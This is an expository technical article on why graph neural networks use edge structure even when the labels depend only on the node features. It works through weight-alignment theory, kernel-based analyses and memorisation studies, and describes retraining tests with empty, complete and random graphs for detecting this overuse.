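# Why graph neural networks use graph structure when the labels do not depend on it, and how to detect it

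## What a graph neural network computes, and when a label does not depend on the graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. The graph consists of nodes, each with a vector of numbers called its features, and edges, each joining two nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are articles, and an edge joins two articles when one cites the other. A GNN may predict something about each node, about pairs of nodes or about the whole graph. Applications include drug discovery, traffic forecasting and product recommendation.

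People choose a GNN because they expect the edges to help predict the label, the quantity of interest. But the label may depend on the node features alone, or its correlation with the edges may be a coincidence in the available data. Many GNNs could then make predictions without using the edges. Trained networks often use them anyway, which can reduce accuracy and make predictions fail when the graphs change. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) documented this behaviour and analysed its causes in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*.

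### One layer, worked by hand

Most GNNs work by message passing. In the general form that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, give, each layer computes a node's new vector from two things: the node's own previous vector, and an aggregate of its neighbours' previous vectors that does not depend on the order of the neighbours. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues study the version in which the aggregate is a plain sum. Write xᵢ for the features of node i and sᵢ for the sum of its neighbours' features. One layer computes

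hᵢ = σ(W₁xᵢ + W₂sᵢ + b)

The function σ is a fixed nonlinear function (commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the bias vector b. The entries of W₁ are called root weights and act on the node itself, while those of W₂ are called topological weights and act on its neighbours. Each further layer repeats the step with its own matrices and with h in place of x, so after k layers a node's vector can depend on nodes up to k edges away.

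To label a whole graph, the network adds up the final vectors of all n nodes and multiplies the total by one last matrix, the readout:

ŷ = W₃(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

In a two-class problem the sign of ŷ gives the predicted class.

Suppose the nodes of a three-node path, A–B–C, have the values 2, −3 and 2. We set all three weights to 1 and omit σ and b to simplify the arithmetic.

| Node | Own feature | Sum of neighbours' features | New value |
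|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The new values add up to −1, so the network predicts the negative class. If we keep the features but move one edge so that A is in the middle instead of B, the new values become 1, −1 and 4. These add up to 4, so the prediction flips to positive. Suppose the true label is the sign of the sum of the features. The sum is 1 in both graphs, so the correct answer is positive both times, and the network gets the first graph wrong only because of where the edges are.

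The reason is a matter of counting. When the network adds up all the neighbour sums, each node's feature enters once for every edge at that node. The number of edges at a node is its degree, dᵢ, and the total for a one-layer network without σ and b is therefore

W₁(x₁ + … + xₙ) + W₂(d₁x₁ + … + dₙxₙ)

In the first graph B has degree 2, so its −3 counts twice in the second bracket. Deeper networks with nonlinear functions respond to finer details of how the nodes are connected, but degrees alone can make a prediction wrong.

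### Which networks can ignore a graph

If W₂ is zero in the example, the three values stay at 2, −3 and 2, and the total is 1 whichever nodes the edges connect. In general, if W₂ = 0 in every layer, each node's final vector is a function φ of that node's own features, and the output, W₃(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)), does not depend on the edges.

A GNN with zero topological weights is a set model. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that a function of a set does not depend on the order of the elements exactly when it can be written as ρ(Σφ(x)), which means transforming each element with φ, adding the results, and transforming the sum with ρ. (Their proof covers elements from a countable collection; for real numbers, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size.) The GNN has this form, with its linear readout as ρ. For node-level prediction, setting the topological weights to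 zero leaves an ordinary feed-forward network that processes each node separately.

Deleting all the edges empties every neighbour sum, which has the same effect as setting W₂ to zero. An empty-graph model is the same architecture trained on the same nodes with all edges removed. The GNN can compute the same function on the original graphs by copying that model's root weights and setting the topological weights to zero. So if the empty-graph model is more accurate, the difference is not due to a limit on what the GNN can represent.

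All of this requires separate root and topological weights, which the best-known architecture, the graph convolutional network (GCN), does not have. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the GCN, in which a node's new vector is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, with a single matrix W for all of them. Node j contributes to node i with the fixed weight 1/√((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)). The paper's derivation starts with two free parameters, one for the node and one for the neighbours, and then ties them into one, partly to reduce overfitting. As a result, no choice of W removes the neighbours' contribution without also removing the node's own. On the path with B in the middle, a one-layer GCN gives a total of about 0.18W; with A in the middle, it gives about 1.39W. These totals are equal only when W is zero, and then the network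 predicts nothing.

A graph attention network (GAT) also takes a weighted sum over a node and its neighbours, but it computes the weights from the features using trained parameters, and the weights at each node add up to one. It could therefore put nearly all the weight on the node itself. In *GATE*, Mustafa and Burkholz (2024) tested whether it does. They drew a random graph of 1,000 nodes, assigned each node one of eight classes at random, and gave each node a feature vector that encoded its class, so a network could solve the task by ignoring the neighbours. At its lowest training loss, a one-layer GAT classified 98.4% of the test nodes correctly. A five-layer GAT classified only 26.0% correctly, even though it had fitted every training node.

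The paper's variant, GATE, scores a node and its neighbours with separate attention parameters, and with five layers it reached 100%. The test is extreme, since no real dataset includes the label as a feature, but having that feature should make it easy to ignore the graph. Evidently, training may not find a graph-free solution even when the architecture can express one. The layer with separate W₁ and W₂ has the same weakness, because gradient descent tends to spread the fit over both sets of weights.

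### Labels that need no graph, and three cases that look alike

A label is graph-less if it depends only on the node features, so changing the edges never changes it. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues give the example of molar mass, which depends on the atoms in a molecule and not on the bonds. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Their bonds are different and their boiling points are very different, but they have the same molar mass.

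Whether a label is graph-less depends on what information the nodes contain. A molecule's mass is graph-less if every atom is a node, but many molecular datasets leave out the hydrogen atoms. Hexane and cyclohexane then both appear as six carbon atoms, and only the edges, which form a chain in hexane and a ring in cyclohexane, show that hexane has two more hydrogens and weighs more. Mass is therefore not graph-less in these datasets unless the features include a hydrogen count.

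The definition describes how the label is generated, but it does not specify how the edges and the label are related in a particular dataset. People often confuse three possible situations.

(a) The structure is independent of the label. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues built such a dataset, called Sum. Each graph has 20 nodes with 128 random features per node, and each possible edge exists with probability 1/2. The label depends only on the sum of the node features. If a network uses the edges, its output depends on something irrelevant to the label, as in the three-node example. With limited training data, it can also fit chance patterns in the training graphs. This lowers accuracy on new graphs of the same kind, and may lower it much more on graphs of another kind.

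(b) The structure correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Such a pattern is a structural shortcut. For example, a laboratory might take most of its active compounds from one chemical family, whose members share a ring that has nothing to do with the activity. A network that detects the ring will do well on the training compounds and equally well on held-out compounds from the same laboratory, but it will fail on compounds from elsewhere. A good score on the ordinary test set therefore does not reveal the problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term shortcut learning for cases like this, where a decision rule passes tests on data drawn from the training distribution but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is drawn from a different one.

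A label that does not depend on the graph can still correlate with it. A molecule's molar mass does not depend on its bonds, but heavier molecules usually have more bonds, so a network could make a fair estimate of the mass by counting edges.

(c) The structure is informative, but the network cannot use it. If a graph has two classes of nodes and every edge joins nodes of opposite classes, one neighbour's class is enough to determine a node's own. A GCN, however, mixes each node's features with those of the other class, which may blur the difference between the classes. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports that GCNs and GATs do poorly on graphs where neighbours tend to belong to different classes, and recommends keeping a node's own vector separate from the aggregate of its neighbours' vectors.

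From the outside, this situation looks just like independence, because in both cases accuracy may rise when the edges are removed. Someone who confuses the two may discard a graph that a better network could have used. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suspect that Proteins, a benchmark for telling enzymes from other proteins, is such a case. A set model beat four GNNs on the original graphs, but the same GNNs beat the set model after the researchers added edges to even out the degrees. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the modified graphs also had extra connections and labels marking which edges were new.

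Even specialists blur these distinctions. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025), a critique of graph learning benchmarks, describes the 2024 results as overfitting to spurious correlations in the structure. For the coin-toss graphs, this is true only if "spurious" means accidental correlations in a finite sample, because the edges carry no information about the label. Accidental correlations fade as the training set grows, whereas a shortcut persists as long as the new data come from the same source.

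Graph overfitting occurs when a GNN uses the graph even though ignoring it would give better test accuracy, so whether it occurs depends on the test set. It can appear on an ordinary test set when the structure is independent of the label, or when the structure is informative but the network cannot use that information. A structural shortcut improves accuracy on an ordinary test set, so it counts as graph overfitting only on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set where the correlation between structure and label has weakened or reversed.

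### Kinds of graphs

Because degrees decide how often each node counts, experiments on graph-less labels mostly compare graphs whose degrees vary by different amounts.

In a regular graph, all nodes have the same degree r. The total for the one-layer network above simplifies to (W₁ + rW₂)(x₁ + … + xₙ), so the edges only rescale the sum of the features. Connecting all three nodes of the example to one another gives a total of 3, which has the correct sign even though the topological weight is as large as the root weight. A network can therefore be accurate on regular graphs even if it uses the graph heavily.

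A star graph is the opposite extreme. Its only edges join one central node to each of the others. (The path A–B–C is a star with three nodes.) In a star with 20 nodes, the centre's features count 19 times in the neighbour sums and each other node's features count once, so the centre's features can easily outweigh the rest.

The random graph G(n,p) has n nodes, and each possible edge is present independently with probability p. On average, a node has degree (n−1)p, which is 9.5 for 20 nodes and p = 0.5, but degrees vary from node to node. Such graphs usually weight the nodes more unevenly than regular graphs do, but less unevenly than stars.

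When the labels belong to nodes, homophily also matters. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and a graph with little of it is heterophilic. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) measures it by the edge homophily ratio, the fraction of edges that join nodes with the same label, and treats values of 0.5 or more as typically high. But the meaning of a given ratio depends on the classes, because edges placed at random give a ratio of about 0.5 with two equally large classes and about 0.14 with seven. A graph with a low ratio can still be useful. If there are two classes and every edge joins nodes from different classes, the ratio is zero, but any neighbour's label is enough to determine a node's own.

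### The order of the tests

Someone with a dataset and a GNN seldom knows in advance which situation applies. Five tests narrow it down, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Retrain the same architecture with the edges removed or replaced. Would the network have been more accurate without this graph?
2. Train a simple classifier on structural counts alone, such as the numbers of nodes and edges. Does the structure predict the label even without the node features?
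3. Change the graphs given to a trained model while its weights and the node features stay fixed. Do this model's predictions depend on the edges?
4. Test the model on data in which a suspected structural pattern no longer goes along with the label. Does the accuracy survive?
5. Apply explanation methods, which score the nodes and edges behind a prediction. Which parts of the graph seem to drive it?

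## Why gradient descent keeps the graph in use

A GNN with separate root and topological weights can ignore its graph by setting the topological weights to zero. Whether it does so depends on training. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and only some of them use the edges. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the training error, and it tends to reach particular kinds of solution, a tendency called its implicit bias.

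In a linear GNN, gradient descent favours solutions with small weights, and using the edges makes the weights smaller. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that it therefore does not favour a solution that ignores the graph, even though such a solution might seem simpler.

### The smallest weights on a regular graph

Consider the one-layer network for whole graphs again, without the nonlinear function, the bias or the readout. The label y is +1 or −1, the output is a single number, and the weights are two vectors, w₁ (root) and w₂ (topological). By the counting argument above, the output is

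f = w₁·s + w₂·t

where s = x₁ + … + xₙ is the sum of the node features and t = d₁x₁ + … + dₙxₙ is the same sum with each node weighted by its degree. The network is therefore an ordinary linear classifier with s and t as its inputs, and the edges matter only through t.

Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training graph correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every output and changes no sign, so the usual classification losses keep falling as the weights grow, and only the direction of growth matters. By a theorem that Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues proved in 2018, the direction for this network is the one that solves the following problem:

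minimise ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖², subject to y(w₁·s + w₂·t) ≥ 1 for every training graph

The left side of the constraint is the graph's margin, or how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. The solution has the smallest weights that give every graph a margin of at least 1. Equivalently, it has the largest margin for weights of a fixed size.

If every node has degree r, then t = rs, and the constraint becomes y(w₁ + rw₂)·s ≥ 1. Only the combination w₁ + rw₂ affects the output, so the network can reach the same output in many ways, and the minimisation settles which one it is. At the minimum, each weight vector is a weighted sum of the inputs that it multiplies, with the same coefficients α for both:

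w₁ = Σ αys and w₂ = Σ αy(rs)

So w₂ = rw₁, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call weight alignment. To see why the minimum lies there, suppose each node has one feature, r is 5, and the data require w₁ + 5w₂ = 26.

| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ + 5w₂ | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root weight only | 26 | 0 | 26 | 676 |
| Topological weight only | 0 | 5.2 | 26 | 27.04 |
| Smallest weights | 1 | 5 | 26 | 26 |

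The solution that uses the graph has 1/26 of the squared norm of the one that ignores it, or 1/(1 + r²) in general. A unit of topological weight adds five times as much to the output as a unit of root weight, because each node's feature enters the neighbour sums five times. In the last row, 25/26 of the output comes through the edges, although the label does not depend on them.

At every step of training, the gradient for w₂ is r times the gradient for w₁, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ equals rw₁ after every step. From a random start, the difference w₂ − rw₁ never changes, and it becomes negligible as the weights grow. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained linear GNNs, with one or two layers and a readout, on regular graphs of several degrees, and the ratio of topological to root weights converged to r each time. Their proof also covers deeper linear networks, where the alignment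 holds in each layer.

The exact ratio depends on the optimiser and the architecture, but none of the following changes brings w₂ to zero. Adam, the variant of gradient descent used in the real-data experiments, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels the factor r. With weights starting at zero, this gives w₂ = w₁, and the edges carry 5/6 of the output instead of 25/26. If the network averages over neighbours instead of summing, plain gradient descent also gives w₂ = w₁, and using the graph halves the squared norm. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared size of all weights equally, also favours small weights, so it does not remove the effect.

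### A larger, noisier copy of the signal

The lemma covers only regular training graphs. It takes only elementary algebra, which is not in the paper, to see what changes when the degrees vary. Write d̄ for the mean degree of a graph. Then

t = d̄s + e, where e = (d₁ − d̄)x₁ + … + (dₙ − d̄)xₙ

The degree-weighted sum t equals the signal, which is the feature sum s times the mean degree, plus an error term. The path from the first section has features 2, −3 and 2 and degrees 1, 2 and 1, so s is 1 and the mean degree is 4/3. The signal is therefore 4/3. Since t is −2, the error is −10/3, which is larger in magnitude than the signal.

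Suppose the features are independent of the edges and of one another, with mean zero and equal variance. Then e is uncorrelated with s, and the standard deviation of e divided by that of d̄s equals the coefficient of variation (COV) of the degrees, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The edges thus give the network a second copy of the signal that is d̄ times larger and has relative noise equal to the COV. This relative noise is zero on regular graphs, about 0.22 on random graphs with 20 nodes and p = 0.5, and about 2.1 on stars with 20 nodes.

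Training starts by using this copy. In the first gradient step from zero, the errors largely cancel across a big training set, and w₂ is close to d̄w₁, as it would be on regular graphs. If training stopped there and the features were normally distributed, the network would misclassify about 7% of new random graphs of this kind and about a third of new stars. Further training can correct this, but only if it causes errors on the training graphs.

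Three small graphs show how that happens. Each is a three-node path with a positive label, and its features are listed in the order end, middle, end. The last two columns give the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 on all the graphs up to and including that row.

| Graph added | s | t | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2, −3, 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| −1, 3, −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

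After training on the first graph, w₂ is 4/3 of w₁, where 4/3 is the mean degree. These weights give the second graph an output of −0.2, which is wrong. Adding the second graph to the training set corrects this by making w₂ negative, but the third graph then gets an output of −0.2. Once all three graphs are in the training set, the smallest weights that fit them all include a topological weight of exactly zero. With 128 features per node, as in the Sum dataset, chance patterns can occur in far more directions, and ruling them out takes many more graphs.

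### "Even with infinite data"

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues claim that a GNN may fail to learn a solution that ignores the graph "even with infinite data". The claim is correct, but the result they prove depends on the network being trained on regular graphs.

If the three graphs in the table were triangles instead of paths, every node would have degree 2 and t would equal 2s. The smallest weights would be w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. More triangles could rescale these weights but could not change their ratio, because all weights with the same value of w₁ + 2w₂ give the same output on every triangle. The training examples therefore cannot distinguish a network that ignores the edges from one that relies on them. Mixing regular graphs of different degrees does not help either, because the output has the correct sign on all of them whenever w₁ and w₂ both have the correct sign. Errors from relying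 on the edges can appear only on graphs that are not regular, such as stars.

On irregular graphs with independent features, by contrast, only w₂ = 0 fits every graph in an unlimited training set. If w₂ is not zero, some graphs will have a feature sum just above zero and an error term large enough to make the output negative, so the model will misclassify them. The failure here comes from having too few examples or stopping training too early, and it should fade as the dataset grows.

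The published experiments do not reach that limit. The largest training set in the Sum experiments had 4,000 graphs, while the network had about 16,000 parameters. The topological weights had a larger norm than the root weights at every training-set size, on regular graphs, random graphs, stars and preferential-attachment graphs (in which new nodes tend to join nodes that already have many edges). This is consistent with the idea that the topological weights receive a larger copy of the signal, but does not establish how quickly they would shrink with more data.

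The distinction determines what kind of extra data would help. More graphs from the same source can fix a finite-sample problem, but if the training graphs make the two solutions indistinguishable, only graphs with a different structure will help.

Real data can be of the second kind without being regular. In compounds of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen that have only single bonds, each carbon atom has four neighbours, each oxygen two and each hydrogen one. If every atom is a node whose features encode its element, the degree-weighted sum is then a fixed function of the atom counts. Suppose a linear GNN is trained to predict molar mass from such compounds. To give carbon its mass of 12, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 4w₂ = 12, and the smallest weights that do are 12/17 and 48/17. The network will be exact on every compound of this type. But in ethylene a double bond joins the two carbon atoms,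 so each has only three neighbours, and the network would predict a mass of about 22 instead of 28.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes a linear network, separable data and training long enough for the direction of the weights to settle. On regular graphs, the last two conditions matter less for a single layer, by the equal-ratio argument about gradients. With a readout or several layers, the minimisation problem can have stationary points that are not the global minimum. The alignment still holds at those points, but the weights may not be the smallest possible.

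Linearity is the largest restriction, since practical GNNs use nonlinear functions such as ReLU. However, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a ReLU network with pairs of opposite hidden units can reproduce any linear network. It can therefore also represent a solution that relies on the edges but is correct on every regular graph of a given degree. This does not prove that training finds such a solution.

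The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. The networks in the Sum experiments used ReLU, and their topological weights were larger than their root weights. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also ran the task with an attention network, a graph transformer (which applies the attention mechanism of language models to graphs) and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which passes the sum over a node and its neighbours through a small feed-forward network. In all three, accuracy varied with the type of graph, which would not happen if the networks ignored the edges. Their paper leaves the theory of nonlinear networks, including attention models and transformers, to future work. *Convergence of gradient based training for linear Graph Neural Networks* (January 2025) still dealt with the linear case and described convergence in GNNs as little explored.

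### How the graph enters training on nodes

When the labels belong to nodes, researchers have approached the question by asking how a correction at one node affects the others. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Graph Neural Networks Learn*, based their analysis on the neural tangent kernel. All nodes share the same weights, so a training step that improves the prediction at node u also moves the prediction at node v. The kernel is a table with one entry, Θ(u,v), for each pair of nodes, which measures how strongly the two predictions move together. Formally, it is the dot product of their gradients with respect to the weights. In one step with learning rate η, the prediction at v changes by

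η Σ Θ(u,v)(yᵤ − fᵤ)

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes u, and yᵤ − fᵤ is the current error at u. Errors at labelled nodes thus spread to other nodes in proportion to the kernel, and a network generalises well if they spread mainly to nodes with the same label.

In a GNN, corrections made during training spread along the graph. Yang and colleagues consider networks in which each layer multiplies the node vectors by the adjacency matrix A, whose entries show which nodes share an edge. They derived a formula for the kernel of very wide networks, which determines how much a correction at one node changes the prediction at another. In this formula, every layer multiplies the kernel by A on both sides. The simplest case is a one-layer linear network whose input is just an identifier for each node. Its kernel is A², whose entry for two nodes is the number of neighbours they have in common,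 so a correction at one node reaches exactly those nodes that share a neighbour with it.

In an extreme test of the idea, Yang and colleagues replaced the kernel with a power of the adjacency matrix and used it to pass errors between nodes, with no node features or trained weights. On Arxiv, a large benchmark graph, this procedure reached 70.1% test accuracy, against 71.7% for a GNN and 55.5% for a network that saw only the features. On Products, another large benchmark, it reached 78.3%, against 75.6% and 61.1% for the same two networks. A kernel built only from edges can therefore account for much of a GNN's accuracy when neighbours tend to share labels, although this does not prove that a trained GNN works the same way.

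The rest of their study compares three matrices in pairs: the kernel, the graph, and an ideal kernel that links exactly the nodes that share a label. The alignment of two matrices is the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as a long list of numbers, and it is 1 when they are proportional. The alignment of the kernel with the graph shows how closely the spread of corrections follows the edges. The alignment of the kernel with the ideal kernel indicates how well the network should generalise. The alignment of the graph with the ideal kernel measures homophily.

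Yang and colleagues generated graphs with less and less homophily and trained a GCN on them. The kernel stayed close to the graph throughout, so it moved away from the ideal kernel, and test accuracy fell sharply. They also merged nodes step by step in two real graphs until no edges remained. When more of the graph was present, the kernel was closer to the ideal on Cora, a homophilic citation network, but further from it on Texas, a heterophilic graph.

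These experiments show that the GCN's kernel follows the graph, but not that training favored the graph over an alternative, because a GCN cannot ignore the edges. Even with separate root and topological weights, the kernel still depends on the graph, at least in a single linear layer. If K is the matrix of dot products between node features, the kernel of such a layer is K + AKA. The first term comes from the root weights and the second from the topological weights. On an r-regular graph, each entry of the second term sums r² dot products, while each entry of the first is a single dot product. The same r² appears in the norm argument.

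The kernel of a real network can also change during training, which the theory for very wide networks excludes. Yang and colleagues found that the kernel moved closer overall to the ideal one during training on every dataset they examined, including heterophilic graphs, so the network partly adapts to a graph that does not suit it.

### Memorisation when neighbours disagree

Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied what happens to training nodes when the graph predicts their labels poorly. They call a node memorised if the network predicts its label confidently only when trained on that label. To measure this, they trained one model with a set of candidate nodes and another with different nodes in their place. A candidate's score is the first model's probability for the correct label minus the second model's, and a score above 0.5 counts as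 memorisation.

A three-layer GCN was trained on syn-cora, a family of synthetic graphs with node features from Cora and a controlled level of homophily. The results are averages over three runs.

| Edge homophily | Mean score | Share of candidates memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.71 | 83.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 46.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 26.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

During training, the alignment between kernel and graph rose at all five levels, including those where neighbours mostly had different labels. Jamadandi and colleagues conclude that the GCN keeps using the graph even when it doesn't help, in which case it has to memorise individual labels to reduce its training error. They found the same pattern on nine real graphs.

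The table's figures are reliable, but they support this explanation less than they appear to. The mean memorisation score is essentially the gap between a network's performance on training nodes and on unseen ones, so the figures mostly just show that a GCN generalises worse as homophily falls. The graph in the top row is also informative, because at zero homophily every neighbour's label rules out a class. That row therefore shows a network failing to use an informative graph, rather than a case where the labels are independent of the graph.

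At the end of training, the memorisation rate had a correlation of −0.97 with the kernel's alignment to the ideal kernel and −0.88 with its alignment to the graph. These correlations also need care, because they compare only five levels of homophily. If following the graph caused memorisation, one would expect the second correlation to be positive, but the networks whose kernels aligned most closely with the graph memorised least. Jamadandi and colleagues explain that those were the homophilic graphs, where following the edges helps. That is plausible, but it means that homophily drives both memorisation and alignment with the graph, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of relying on the graph.

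On real graphs the correlations were weaker, at −0.79 and −0.58. They cover only eight of the nine datasets. The researchers left out Pubmed, saying it strongly resists memorisation, but the GCN memorised 8.1% of the candidates there, close to the 9.7% on Cora, which they kept.

The accompanying proof uses geometry to show that if the kernel makes a small angle with the graph, and the graph makes a large angle with the ideal kernel, then the kernel must also make a large angle with the ideal kernel. For example, if the first two angles are 30° and 90°, the third is at least 60°. The proof assumes that training increases alignment with the graph, so it cannot explain why this happens. The experiments also do not fully agree on whether it does. Jamadandi and colleagues report a rise on all nine real graphs, including Texas, while Yang and colleagues describe different trends on homophilic and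 heterophilic graphs.

A more informative comparison would use a network that can ignore the graph. Jamadandi and colleagues tracked the kernel only for GCNs, but they also measured memorisation in GraphSAGE, which can ignore a node's neighbours because it has separate weights for them. This made little difference on two heterophilic graphs. GraphSAGE memorised 46.0% of the candidates on Chameleon, against 52.9% for the GCN, and 54.5% on Squirrel, against 53.6%.

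This may be because GraphSAGE did not use its freedom to ignore the graph, as the norm argument would predict for a linear network. Or the features may contain too little information about the labels, in which case a network without any edges would also have to memorise. A further measurement gives the second explanation some support. For each candidate, the researchers found the three training nodes with the most similar features, regardless of edges, and counted how many had a different label. On Chameleon the share was 84% for memorised nodes and 74% for the others, so similar features with conflicting labels played a part. Training a model on the same nodes with an empty graph would help to separate the two explanations.

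The finding also does not apply directly to the graph-level tasks that the weight-alignment lemma covers. On four molecular datasets with one label per graph, a GCN memorised none of the candidate graphs until the researchers added random noise to the node features.

### Attention networks and more recent theory

GATs keep using the neighbours for a different reason. Mustafa and Burkholz traced the failure of their five-layer GAT to how it computes attention.

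For two connected nodes i and j to ignore each other, each must score itself well above the other. A GAT computes all these scores with one shared set of attention parameters. Without the nonlinear function, the difference between the score that i gives to j and the one it gives to itself is exactly the negative of the corresponding difference at j, so whatever reduces the influence of j on i increases the influence of i on j. The nonlinear function makes it possible for both nodes to ignore each other, but Mustafa and Burkholz argue that this generally requires large attention parameters.

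Training makes such parameters hard to reach. For each hidden feature, gradient descent with very small steps keeps one quantity constant: the squared size of the incoming weights, minus the squared attention parameter, minus the squared size of the outgoing weights. The attention parameter can therefore grow only if the incoming weights grow or the outgoing ones shrink. But those weights also set the scale of the network's output, so a deep network can change them only slightly. As an attention parameter grows, its relative change per step also gets smaller.

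GATs can overcome this obstacle, since some of those in the experiment reached 100% test accuracy later in training. The effect in linear GNNs is different because the solution that fits the data with the smallest weight norm uses the edges. A GAT may have a better solution available but move towards it slowly.

Wang and colleagues give a more general theory of node classification that covers GCNs, GATs and graph transformers. They prove that using more edges in a prediction makes the vectors of connected nodes more similar, which makes the training labels easier to fit and encourages overfitting. They measure this similarity with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between connected nodes' vectors after adjusting for degree. They also derive an upper bound on the gap between training and test error, which depends on the number of edges the network effectively uses and the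 size of its weights.

The norm argument also relies on edges making fitting easier. But an upper bound on the error only limits how badly a network that uses many edges could generalise. It does not show whether gradient descent will produce such a network when the label does not need the graph. For nonlinear and attention models, this still has to be tested experimentally.

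## Retraining with the graph removed or replaced

The most direct test is to retrain the same network on a graph with no edges. If this empty-graph model is more accurate on held-out data, using the graph made the original network less accurate. Training on complete and random graphs also helps explain the result, because their edges are placed independently of the label.

### The procedure

1. Choose an architecture with separate root and topological weights, and fix its depth, width and readout.
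2. Prepare four versions of the dataset with the same nodes, features and labels: the original graphs, empty graphs, complete graphs (with an edge between every two nodes) and random graphs with about as many edges as the originals.
3. Tune the network separately on each version, with the same list of settings and the same validation data.
4. Retrain the best setting for each version many times, with the same random seeds and data splits throughout, and measure accuracy on test data that played no part in the tuning.
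5. Compare the full spread of the results as well as the averages.

Separate tuning matters because the edges change the size of the numbers inside the network. In a complete graph with 30 nodes, every neighbour sum has 29 terms, and in an empty graph it has none, so a learning rate that works well for one version may work badly for another. Poor tuning can easily produce a gap between versions that looks like an effect of the graph. In the 2025 *Position* paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues enlarged and retuned GINE, a version of GIN that also uses edge features, and its error on a large molecular dataset was more than 20% below the figure other papers had cited for years.

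Each replacement removes something different. Empty graphs stop all message passing between nodes. Complete graphs with the same number of nodes all have the same structure, so the edges carry no information, but each node's vector can still depend on all the others. Random graphs keep roughly the original number of edges but place them at random. If a network does equally well on original and complete graphs, and better than on empty ones, it gains from mixing the nodes' features, and it doesn't matter much which nodes the edges join.

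When the labels belong to the nodes of one large graph, a complete graph is usually impractical, since 100,000 nodes would need about five billion edges.

### Why the architecture must stay fixed

A GNN with separate root and topological weights can exactly match the model trained on empty graphs by setting its topological weights to zero. If it does worse when trained on the original graphs, training led to a solution that uses the edges even though the GNN had the capacity for a better one. This inference fails if the model without edges has a different architecture.

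The best-known early evidence had that weakness. In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) re-evaluated five GNNs on nine datasets, in more than 47,000 training runs. They kept tuning and testing strictly separate, which earlier work often had not done. The published results for GIN, for instance, were validation accuracies. They also trained baselines that never received the edges. For three of the four chemical datasets, the baseline summed each graph's node features and passed the total to a small feed-forward network.

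No GNN beat the baseline on DD or Proteins, where the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins, or on Enzymes, where the task is to assign each enzyme to one of six classes. On NCI1, a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit tumour growth, the best GNN reached 80.0% and the baseline only 69.8%. When Errica and colleagues gave the NCI1 baseline 10,000 hidden units and no regularisation, it fitted only about 67% of the training molecules, while GIN could fit nearly all of them. They took this as a sign that the structure matters for fitting the data. But 67% is lower than the tuned baseline's accuracy on test molecules, so the oversized version may just have trained badly.

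These results showed that the GNNs were no better than simple models on three popular datasets, but as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues pointed out in 2024, this did not establish graph overfitting. The baselines were not instances of the GNNs and may have performed better because of their design. Design can affect accuracy a great deal. On Roman-Empire, a heterophilic node-classification dataset, a plain GAT classified 51.1% of the nodes correctly in the experiments for *Position*. The published figure for GAT on the same graph was 80.9%, from a version with extra feed-forward layers after each aggregation and a few other changes.

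If a GNN does better with edges than without, the structure may be informative, or the gain may come from the extra weights that the edges bring into use. Extra capacity cannot explain why a GNN does better without edges. In an empty graph, the topological weights only multiply zeros, so they receive no training, and roughly half the weights in each layer are idle. Complete and random graphs use those weights without supplying the original structure, so training on them helps distinguish the two explanations for a gain with edges.

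### A task with a known answer

In the Sum task from the first section, the label does not depend on the edges, so the edges can affect accuracy only through training. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a one-layer network on random graphs with edge probability 0.5 and again on the same nodes without edges. Over ten runs, its test accuracy was 94.5% with edges (standard deviation 0.9) and 97.5% without them (0.7). The edges more than doubled the error rate, from 2.5% to 5.5%.

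A second experiment shows that the difference in idle weights does not fully explain this gap, although a network with more working parameters may overfit more. The researchers kept one set of node features and labels and changed only the edges, drawing them from regular graphs of degree 10, random graphs with edge probability 0.6, stars and preferential-attachment graphs. They trained the same network on 11 training-set sizes, from 20 to 4,000 graphs. A network that did not use the edges would have had the same learning curve for every graph type. The curves differed widely, even though all these networks had the same working weights and labels, and accuracy was highest on regular graphs at every training-set size.

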